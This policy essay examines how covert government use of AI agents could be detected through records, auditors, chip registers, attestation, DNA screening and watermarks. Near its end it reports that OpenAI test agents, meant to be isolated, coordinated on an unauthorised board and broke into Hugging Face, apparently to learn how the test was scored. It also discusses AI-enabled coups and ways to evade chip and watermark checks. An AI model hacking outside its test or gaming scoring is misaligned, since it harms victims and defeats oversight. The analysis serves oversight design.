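The securities industry wants the opposite. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the trade group SIFMA proposes that failing to keep a particular item should not by itself create a presumption that a firm's record-keeping was unreasonable. This is fair to a bank with millions of messages, some of which will go missing by accident. It makes less sense for a log that software writes automatically. A fault could explain a gap of a few minutes, but it would be a poor explanation for ninety days without logs from 2,000 agents.

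No one can draw an adverse inference from a missing record until the auditor knows that the AI work took place.

### Who the law protects for speaking up

For a project on private hardware, that knowledge would probably come from a person. Several laws protect people who report wrongdoing involving AI, but most would be of little use to the agency's staff.

| Law | Whom it protects | Would it help the agency's staff? |
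|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety staff at developers of the most advanced models who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law | No, because the agency does not develop such models |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, extended to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Workers and contractors in public bodies and companies | Yes, once the logging duties apply, unless the matter concerns national security |
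| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civilian employees, but not those in intelligence agencies | Yes, if they reasonably believe that the project is illegal or an abuse of authority |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill from May 2025 | People working in the AI industry | Probably not, and Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025 |

The newest American whistleblower measures focus on the companies that build AI, where the best-known whistleblowers have worked. The older law on federal employees fits the agency better, but it has a gap that a disclosure law would fill. A technician who installs five servers may not know what they are for and so have no reason to suspect an abuse of authority. If a disclosure law required a register entry, the technician could look for one and report its absence without knowing anything about journalists.

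Whistleblowers risk their careers, and protection after the fact often means years of litigation, so the SEC also pays them. In fiscal 2025 it awarded about $60 million to 48 people and received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds. The awards are a share of the penalties that the SEC collects. A case against a government agency might produce no penalty, so rewards under a disclosure law would have to be fixed amounts paid from public funds. Rewards also attract false and trivial reports, and someone has to screen them before an innocent official's name leaks.

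### When the principal controls the overseers

All of this assumes that the agency head cannot choose who is involved. Five servers could be run by four or five people. One could buy the servers, another could install and maintain them, and two or three could write the agents' instructions and read the results. If each of five people independently had a 5% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With fifty people, it would be about 92%. If the agency head chose five loyal people who each had a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be about 5%.

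The principal may also control the auditors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Legal protections may therefore fail to keep auditors in their jobs.

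Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, describe an extreme form of this problem. They identify three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the models it helped to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking or weapons design.

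The study recommends that AI developers tell outsiders how they are using their computing power, what their models can do and which rules the models follow. It also recommends giving several independent groups access to powerful AI and adopting security measures that bind senior executives. It advises governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and to buy military AI from more than one supplier.

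These arguments concern systems more capable than today's, and the study has no past AI-enabled coup to test them against. They also concern larger projects than the agency's. A report on how a leading developer uses its computing power could reveal a huge secret project inside the company, but it would not cover five servers running a downloaded model in a ministry. The agency's project needs no exclusive technology or army, and it could seriously harm journalists long before anyone called it a coup.

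### Dividing the oversight

A legislature can make its auditor harder to capture by barring the people under audit from dismissing the auditor. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, for example, serves a single fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove them early. The office has a legal right to most agencies' records and can sue for them, although the president can block suits over some intelligence records. These protections would help against a hostile agency head or president, but much less if the president's party also controlled Congress and put loyalty first.

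Control over the records can be divided too. The agency's software could compute a hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The agency could send the hash to the audit office, a court and the national archive without revealing the text. If it later edited the log, the new version would not match the three stored hashes, and the agency head would have to corrupt all three institutions to hide the change. The hashes would also be dated, so the agency couldn't invent ninety days of logs after an auditor started asking, though they wouldn't reveal work that the agency had never logged.

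Hashes don't help if the agency destroys the log itself, so somebody else would have to hold a full copy. The SEC similarly requires an outside company that stores a broker-dealer's records to promise to give the SEC access to them. SIFMA wants to abolish this requirement because cloud companies often can't read their clients' data, and many refuse to sign. Encryption would be a problem for the agency's log too, since an auditor can't read an encrypted log if only the agency has the key. A court could hold a second key, but the outside copy would give thieves another place to steal the agency's files, which might include tax or medical records.

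Outside inspectors could look for what the agency left out. J.P. Morgan had to hire an independent consultant to review its handling of messages on personal devices, and other firms accepted similar terms. According to Global Relay's *SEC doubles down on off-channel communications settlements*, 16 firms later asked the SEC to replace their consultants, who were to stay for about two years, with a single internal audit. This suggests that the firms found outside review burdensome. For a government agency, inspectors would need to arrive unannounced, choose which rooms and contractors to visit, and answer to a court or legislature. They could inspect a server room too small to detect by satellite, but only if they knew which building it was in.

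If a principal controls the legislature, the courts and the inspectors, a disclosure duty will not expose the project while that control lasts. The duty could still matter to the few people whose help the project needs. Running an unlogged server is probably not a crime without such a duty, but under one, a technician who does it could be prosecuted by a later government. That risk may be a good reason to refuse or to keep a private copy of the evidence. In the US, a president could remove much of the risk by promising a pardon, though a pardon would not cover state crimes.

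## Checking chips and workloads in the hardware

The agency head can choose loyal technicians and may have allies among the auditors, but the project's forty GPUs come from a manufacturer that the agency doesn't control. Researchers have therefore proposed overseeing AI use through the chips. For example, governments could keep a register of who owns each chip, and manufacturers could build in ways to verify where it is and what it is running.

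### Ansari's ratings

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference by how close they are to practical use, and found that fifteen already have a commercial basis.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology | 15, including token counts, account identity, output filters and rate limits |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling up | 2, including signed attestation of inference |
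| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, and may take five to ten years | 2, including mathematical proofs that a given model produced an output |
| Speculative | Nobody has put the idea into practice | 1, monitoring the energy and cost of each request |

Ansari also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: developer, operator, user and someone who modifies the model. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, but three give partial protection: attestation, signatures that providers add to agents' tool calls, and rate limits.

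Two of those three would not help against the agency, which leaves only attestation. A provider can sign tool calls only if it runs the model. Ansari considers rate limits partly effective because an operator still has to go through a platform to reach commercial scale, but a project on forty private GPUs does not need a platform.

The ratings have limits, most of which Ansari points out. "Currently deployable" means that the underlying technology is in commercial use, not that a regulator could rely on it. The evidence comes from four commercial providers, and the survey doesn't rate private use of open-weight models separately. A second person re-rated the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. Providers don't yet offer some of the mechanisms, including attestation. The adversary ratings assume that they will, so attestation's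 partial rating against a state is a forecast.

### Registers of chip owners

A register would give every advanced chip an identifier and record its owners from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Manufacturers, dealers and owners would report each sale, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the register listed them. Overseers would learn how many chips each owner had, but not what anyone ran on them.

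Ansari's companion survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, uses the same four-point scale and rates registers as near-term. Registers are more practical because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make such chips in 2023.

If the agency had bought its forty GPUs directly, an auditor could find them by searching the register for the agency's name. If the consulting company had bought them, the auditor would have to search for the names of the agency's contractors. The register would still be better evidence than the agency's accounts, because the supplier would have reported the sale and the agency couldn't delete the entry. If the consulting company had rented the servers, the register would list only the cloud host, and the auditor would need the host's billing records as well.

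The legislature or a court would also need a copy of the register, because if a ministry kept the only one, the agency head might be able to have an entry removed.

### Location checks

A location check measures how long a signal takes to reach a chip and return. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

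*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research estimating that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years, with several dozen servers around the world. Ansari rates the software version as near-term. A hardware version with strong tamper protection would need more research.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough for an export official to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. But a circle with a 20-mile radius covers twice the area of Greater London, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a chip was in the agency's basement or in a contractor's office across the city.

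Nor does a chip's location show who is using it, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out.

The check also needs an internet connection. The agency could keep its servers offline, and the chips would never reply. Overseers would notice only if a register listed those forty chips and showed that they should be replying.

### Attestation

Attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, the software that controls it, and signs the result. A verifier then compares this hash with those of approved versions. In Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's service for monitoring data centre chips, NVIDIA's servers make this comparison daily or on request, and the owner sees a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and nobody has altered its firmware, but not which AI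 model is running.

To cover the model, the signed statement would have to include the program that loads it and a hash of the weights. It could then prove to the overseer, who wouldn't have to read any of the text, that one of the agency's servers was running a particular open-weight model with an approved logging program switched on. Attestation could therefore give a downloaded model a log that the person running it can't secretly switch off, which the model's developer can't provide.

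Ansari rates attestation of inference as near-term, because the technology exists and providers mostly haven't offered it to customers. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates attestation strong enough for regulators as requiring R&D. That rating is more relevant to the agency, which has its servers in its own building. Existing protections mainly protect each cloud customer's data from other customers and from the host. They do not protect a GPU from someone who has physical possession of it.

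Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. According to the survey, even a state would struggle to attack thousands of chips one at a time. This is reassuring for treaties about large clusters, but less so when a project needs only forty chips, because it has far fewer to attack.

According to the survey, protected computing on GPUs did not extend to several GPUs working together as of April 2026, although NVIDIA had indicated that a later generation would support this. The limit matters because a large model needs most or all of the GPUs in a server. Fleet Intelligence can attest NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not the older Hopper generation, so it could attest the agency's chips if they were 35 GB300s (Blackwell) but not if they were 40 H800s (Hopper).

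Even perfect attestation would cover only the servers that the agency declared, so the agency could pass every check and still run the project on undeclared ones.

To deal with undeclared chips, some researchers propose requiring every chip to have a licence that a regulator regularly renews. In one version, a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. At that speed, forty GPUs would support about 20 agents instead of 2,000. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as requiring R&D and identifies the main objection as political. Whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's hospitals or a political opponent's computers. The proposal would fail if the agency head had influence over the regulator, because the regulator could renew the agency's licences without asking any questions.

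### Monitoring network links

Inspectors can measure how much data passes between chips or servers, and when, without reading it. They can then check whether the traffic fits the work the owner declared. Software that combined network, power and processor readings recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That test took place in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested such software against people who disguise their work.

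Inference is harder to recognise this way, because copies of a model have little reason to communicate. One proposal would limit traffic between chips outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte a second, to prevent people from joining them into a large training cluster. Each of the agency's five servers would send about 34 kilobytes of text a second, roughly a thirty-thousandth of that limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes limits inside the chip as speculative and limits on the surrounding equipment as near-term.

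Monitoring could help an auditor more by showing whether a log is complete. A sealed device on a server's only network cable could record hashes of everything that went in or out, and the auditor could compare them with the agency's log. The closest design in the survey is a guard processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that checks all data entering and leaving the chip. Its designers say making it physically secure could take several years.

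### Re-running recorded inference

If the agency hands over a log and says that a particular open-weight model produced everything in it, an auditor could test this by rerunning that model on a random sample of the recorded requests. The auditor would need the requests, the replies, the settings and a copy of the weights.

The auditor could feed each recorded reply into the model instead of generating it from scratch. A model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, so the auditor could see whether the model would plausibly have picked each token in the reply. Rounding differences between chips change the probabilities slightly, so the check needs some tolerance, which might let a lightly modified model pass.

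The sample could be small, even if the agency's project made 324 million exchanges in ninety days. If 1% of the records came from a different model and the check recognised every one, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one such record. At 1,000 tokens each, the 300 replies would contain as much text as the agency's servers produce in about seven seconds.

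However, a pass shows only that the model could have given that reply to that request, not that the log is complete. The agency could leave out everything about journalists and submit only the tax letters, so the auditor would also need to compare the logged work with the chips' capacity or with records from the network cable.

The auditor would have to read the sampled text too, unless a trusted machine did the comparison and reported only whether the records matched. Under a similar idea for training, the developer and the inspector would run the checks on a neutral cluster that both trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such checks on training as requiring R&D. Neither of Ansari's surveys separately rates re-running inference.

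Attaching a zero-knowledge proof, a kind of mathematical proof, to each reply would let an auditor verify that a particular model produced it without seeing any text or the model's weights. Ansari reports that researchers have done this for small models, but that for leading models the extra computing is orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use.

### How small a cluster to register

A register or inspection scheme needs a size threshold, or it would cover even laboratories with a single server. The table converts three thresholds into H100s, and then into agents at DeepSeek's rate of about 50 agents per GPU.

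| Rule | Threshold | H100s | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, now revoked | 10²⁰ operations a second, with fast networking | About 50,500 | About 2.5 million |
| US remote-access rule of November 2026 | More than 12 million TPP | 758 | About 38,000 |
| Draft treaty on artificial superintelligence | 16 H100s | 16 | About 800 |

Only the draft treaty's threshold would cover the agency's forty GPUs, and no government has adopted it.

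The agency could try to keep each cluster below 16 GPUs by putting its five servers, with eight GPUs each, in five separate places. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model wouldn't fit on one server, because at one byte per parameter it takes up 671 gigabytes and eight H800s have 640 gigabytes of memory. Linking two servers would provide enough memory but bring the cluster to 16 GPUs, so the agency would have to compress the model or choose a smaller one.

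The threshold would be harder to avoid with newer chips if regulators counted in H100-equivalents, based on TPP. A server with eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s, and one with eight B300s to about 27, so even a single server would have to be registered. The rule would then also cover many universities, hospitals and small companies. Registering a server is a modest burden, but inspecting them all would take a very large staff. A threshold this low is therefore more practical for a register of owners, which auditors can search when they suspect something, than for regular inspections.

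### Chips outside the scheme

Manufacturers have already sold millions of chips, of which perhaps a million can't be traced to an owner. A software location check could cover some of the others if their owners installed it. New hardware features would take much longer. According to one estimate in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, these chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

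Smuggled chips are also hard to count, because public figures are mostly in dollars. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. If an eight-GPU server costs $300,000, as assumed earlier, that would be about 4,300 GPUs, enough for more than 100 projects the size of the agency's. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes a senator's office saying that at least eight Chinese networks had each made deals worth over $100 million. At the same price, those deals would total at least 21,000 GPUs. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

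These conversions are rough because smugglers probably charge more than the normal price, which would mean fewer chips, while the figures also leave out undiscovered networks. The senator was promoting a bill against smuggling, and the March charges are allegations. Still, even the smallest of the three figures is about a hundred times what the agency needs. An American agency would have little reason to buy smuggled chips while it can buy legal ones through a contractor, but that might change if every legal chip were entered in a register.

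Consumer hardware would mostly fall outside the scheme too. Gomes notes that people can run compressed open-weight models on ordinary computers. A high-end gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so 48 of them would match 16 H100s. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to register people who own gaming cards. The agency would find these cards awkward to use because each has too little memory for a large model, but they might be enough for a project with a few dozen agents and a small model.

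A government could also buy chips from manufacturers that don't take part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes conflicting assessments of China's progress. According to one, China's chipmaking is generations behind in key areas, while another describes Chinese chips as approaching recent Western designs. Ansari concludes that hardware oversight depends on a few companies continuing to make almost all advanced chips, and that the most useful mechanisms may not be ready before that changes.

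### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

The Chip Security Act would be the first US law to require some of this. The bill concerns smuggling, and it would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported advanced chips have gone to places such as China. In early December 2026 it was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

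*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which would let the department use software, hardware or periodic inspections. The department would have a year to bring in the requirement, and would have to make companies report signs of tampering and any check that failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that inspections need to be unannounced, because owners could otherwise move the chips beforehand. Eastland reported that the three chip bills going into the defence package had changed very little.

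NVIDIA is requiring some customers to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence, without waiting for a law to mandate it. The software was optional at first, which Tom's Hardware noted would limit its value against smugglers. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software at neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, and that NVIDIA will continue to check in person that chips are still at customers' sites. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data. NVIDIA gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing.

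Neither measure would expose the agency's project if the agency were American, because the bill covers chips that leave the United States and NVIDIA's requirement covers foreign cloud companies. An agency in Poland or Brazil would probably be using exported chips, but the information about them would go to NVIDIA and the US government, so a Polish auditor would have to ask the US government for it.

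The bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end-user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that this record, which would effectively be a chip register, should be compulsory. It might eventually help with a disclosure law, but governments would have to extend it to chips within their own borders and let each country's auditors search it.

### Objections and replies

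In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA didn't confirm his account and had put nothing in writing. Still, NVIDIA's announcement of 30 November 2026 makes it hard to argue that locating chips is infeasible, at least when their owners cooperate.

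Privacy is a stronger objection. A register shows companies' investments, and monitoring software shows how heavily they use their machines, which competitors would like to know. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse registers. They might use one to find out which newspapers and opposition groups had their own AI servers. Supporters can reply that a register reveals far less than a provider's stored conversations, and that attestation can confirm a log exists without revealing its contents. A size threshold would also protect most individuals. But privacy and oversight still conflict, because an auditor would learn most about the agency's project by re-running its records, which is also the most intrusive check.

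Others worry that if a regulator can disable a chip remotely, an attacker who steals the regulator's keys may be able to do the same. According to Wccftech, NVIDIA said its location software identifies the country where a chip is operating and includes no kill switch. The company has also published the code of the program that collects the data, and says the program can't change a customer's settings. This addresses the worry well for location checks and registers, which don't need any power over the chip, but not for licences, which work only if somebody can withhold them. Attestation has a different weakness, because researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the protected areas of ordinary processors.

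Finally, buyers may switch to other chip suppliers. A vice president at International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that honest buyers there already faced more compliance requirements after the remote-access rule. He was willing to use NVIDIA's tool if it helped them get approval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a theoretical model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival country's chip industry, while very loose ones let evasion continue. This suggests starting with inexpensive measures, such as registers and location checks, that give honest buyers little reason to switch. The agency head might still switch, but would have to explain why a government office had bought forty AI chips from an unusual foreign supplier.

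## Tracing AI use from its effects

Even if no register, auditor or location check finds the agency's forty hidden GPUs, its agents' work may still be discovered when somebody uses it. Someone has to make the DNA to turn an AI-designed virus from a file into a real one, a fake news article has to appear somewhere, and a break-in leaves traces on the victim's machines. Overseers who start from such effects don't need to know where the model ran or whose name was on the account.

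### DNA suppliers as a gate

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. Suppose the agency's agents were designing a virus instead of compiling files on journalists. If they used an open-weight model on private machines, no provider would see the design, but the agency would normally have to order DNA to make the virus.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from a US think tank, points out that every order for synthetic DNA reveals both the sequence and the customer. It compared more than 200 possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found synthetic DNA the most promising. Gene-length DNA has only about 200 suppliers, about 70% of them in the US, China and the EU.

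Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and they also check their customers. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards agree on verifying every customer's identity, but agree on asking about a customer's purpose only when the order contains a sequence of concern. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier then investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

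This spares most customers from intrusive questions. It is possible because suppliers have lists of dangerous sequences, whereas an AI provider has no list of requests that only a covert surveillance project would make. But the supplier can't tell from a match whether a person or an AI designed the sequence, so screening could stop the agency's virus without revealing that the agency had used AI.

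### The rules in late 2026

American suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily for decades. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy with penalties that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

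Some AI providers keep text for only thirty days, while DNA order records are kept for eight years. If a suspicious disease outbreak occurred three years after an order, investigators could still look up who had bought the DNA.

The policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. Suppliers may choose to screen private customers, but no general federal rule requires it. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate in January, would direct the Commerce Department to regulate suppliers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and cover every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers.

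The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory for DNA suppliers, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Their companies would benefit from a safeguard that another industry has to operate, but DNA suppliers have also asked for binding rules. Gammack complains that a supplier that skips screening can win customers from competitors that bear its costs and delays.

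*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* says that most countries rely on export controls, which penalise suppliers only after regulators find that they have shipped dangerous sequences abroad without a licence. When IFP published its paper in June, compulsory screening was part of the EU's proposed Biotech Act and a bill in New Zealand, and the UK had named it a priority.

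None of these rules would reliably stop a government. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), from a US commission on biotechnology, describes screening as most useful against accidental orders and unsophisticated buyers, because a state could make its own DNA. The November policy requires new benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, to refuse jobs that an approved screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall warning that machines already in laboratories could still be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back these older machines but doesn't require it.

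### Split orders and shared screening

A buyer can split an order among several suppliers, as the agency might split its requests among AI providers. According to Wang, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised this objection to the new policy. Each supplier might see too little of the order to recognise the danger.

IFP summarises several tests of suppliers, which found that a determined buyer could obtain hazardous sequences because some suppliers screened poorly or not at all. Critics disputed the methods of a 2025 test, but IFP says unpublished tests developed with industry and governments supported the general finding. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a more detailed design for 2024 and 2025, which would vary customers and sequences to examine each part of a supplier's screening.

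Splitting an order also carries a risk for the buyer. Suppose suppliers met IFP's 2030 targets, with 80% of them screening and 90% of those recognising a dangerous sequence. A buyer who couldn't tell which suppliers screened would have a 28% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) of getting one recognisable piece, and about a 2% chance (0.28³) of getting all three if they ordered three such pieces from three suppliers. Splitting therefore helps only when the pieces no longer look dangerous by themselves.

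IFP similarly argues that screening can work without covering every supplier. In its model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefits grow quickly above 50% to 60%. It compares screening to hidden trackers in cars, which sharply reduced theft in some American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had them, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. The new US policy may weaken this effect, because funded researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and a public list would help an evader find the others.

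Shared screening would deal with split orders more directly. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues that suppliers should have legal protection when they share information, and notes that the Senate bill would require screening across suppliers. Shared screening should work better for DNA than for AI requests, because two pieces of the same virus fit together whoever ordered them. A shared service could therefore link the pieces even if the buyers appeared unconnected.

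Companies might object that a central service would see their confidential research. Encrypted comparison could reduce that risk by revealing only the pieces that match a dangerous sequence. Finding pieces that are dangerous only in combination is harder.

Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, doubt that screening gene-length orders alone is enough, because researchers have found new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces. They add that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate. Their doubts are more credible because their employer, the non-profit Sentinel Bio, campaigns for DNA screening. They propose screening shorter pieces and watching for signs of misuse at contract laboratories and other suppliers.

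Institutions that approve requests could also require agencies to disclose AI use. If the agency needed a warrant to search a journalist's phone, the judge could require it to declare whether AI had compiled the evidence and on whose orders. An official who lied would risk punishment for misleading the court. But the agency could avoid this disclosure by not applying for a warrant.

### How a watermark is detected

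AI-generated text can reach the public without being checked, so some AI companies put a statistical watermark in it. In a common method, a program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the model's vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured halves before each new token, then slightly raises the probability of the favoured half. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can detect it by repeating the divisions and counting the favoured tokens.

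Ordinary text should contain about half favoured tokens. If *f* of a text's *T* tokens are favoured, the detector calculates how far the count is from chance:

*z* = (*f* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

For example, 130 favoured tokens out of 200 give a *z* of about 4.2. Unwatermarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 times. If someone edited the text until only 110 of the 200 tokens were favoured, *z* would fall to 1.4, which about one in twelve unwatermarked texts would reach. In a document of 2,000 tokens, the same 55% share would give a *z* of about 4.5, so a watermark can survive more editing in a long document than in a short one. The method works poorly on quotations, names and computer code, where there is often only one sensible next token.

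An auditor who found a watermark in a leaked dossier could show that a particular company's model had probably written it. That would contradict a claim that human analysts had done all the work, but it wouldn't normally identify the customer. A provider could give each customer a different key, but testing a document against millions of keys would produce far more false matches, so a match would have to be stronger to count. Researchers have shown that outsiders can sometimes imitate a watermark, so a match needs other supporting evidence.

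### Watermarks in open-weight models

A provider adds this kind of watermark on its machines while the model is choosing tokens. If the agency runs an open-weight model, it controls the program that chooses the tokens and can leave the watermark out. Developers have therefore tried to train watermarks into the weights. Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove or bypass these watermarks too, by retraining the model, editing its weights or changing how it runs.

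In 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested existing watermarks for open-weight text models against changes that users commonly make, including fine-tuning, merging two models and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. They concluded that the watermarks were not durable, so a user could remove one unintentionally.

In their 2026 review, Mai and colleagues found that research is mixed on whether fine-tuning an image model removes its watermark. They note that if the watermark survives, developers can use it to follow images that people share, but not to investigate what people make in private. After seizing a device, police can use the watermark to identify which model produced an image. Together with other clues, this can help them distinguish someone who made an illegal image from someone who downloaded it.

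### Reconstructing a project afterwards

A model keeps nothing between sessions unless a program stores it, so a ninety-day project needs files recording the agents' instructions, completed work and findings. Talos showed with exposed criminal logs that such files can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from any single request. While the agency's project is running, its server likely holds the best evidence of it.

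The agency can delete the files when the project ends, or encrypt the disks and refuse to give up the key. An unannounced seizure during the project would therefore be much more useful than one a year later. The results are harder to destroy completely, because somebody has to read them. An official may have emailed a dossier to a colleague or saved it on a laptop, where investigators could find it long after the server is gone.

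Other organisations may also have records. Suppose the agents look up journalists in another department's tax database. That department's access log would show which official's account made each query, and thousands of overnight queries would suggest that a program was using the account. The agency head couldn't delete this log without help. The log wouldn't show which model the agents were using, but investigators could ask the official who else had access to the account.

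Invoices can link such evidence to a contractor, and a witness can explain what a file was for. The file's date can then show whether the witness remembered events correctly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigators had far better records when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

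In August, an independent investigation by METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face could discover the break-in on its own, but the messages that helped explain who took part and why came from the attacking side. METR could hardly have studied them without OpenAI's cooperation. A private operator running an open-weight model might have had similar messages during the attack, since agents have to coordinate somehow, but it could have deleted the only copy. Hugging Face would still have known about the attack, but it might never have learned whose agents were responsible.

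Even with a cooperative operator, the public had to wait about six weeks after the attack for the full reports. The victim also had its own computer security staff and a strong reason to investigate. When the agency analyses a journalist's published articles, there is no break-in for the journalist to notice.

### Work that stays inside the organisation

Effects are easiest to see when an agency's work reaches many people. Two thousand AI agents running for ninety days would work about as many hours as 10,000 full-time officials in the same period. If a tax office with 300 staff suddenly sent every taxpayer a detailed personal letter, outsiders could tell that it had automated the work, even without a watermark. The same amount of work on secret dossiers might produce nothing visible outside the agency.

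Surveillance can have visible effects that don't reveal AI's role. Suppose AI agents work out which official has been talking to a journalist, and the ministry transfers that official to a distant office. The official might suspect a reprisal, but the transfer could be an ordinary staffing decision, or a human investigator could have found the source. Planning can leave even less evidence. The agents might spend weeks working out how to weaken a hostile committee and produce a single page, which the agency head could read and destroy.

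DNA screening is unusual because suppliers can stop an order before anyone is harmed. A watermark is useful only once someone has the text, and an investigation usually begins after a leak, a complaint or an attack. Evidence found that late can still support a prosecution or help an official who lost their post get compensation, but it can't restore the anonymity of a journalist's source.
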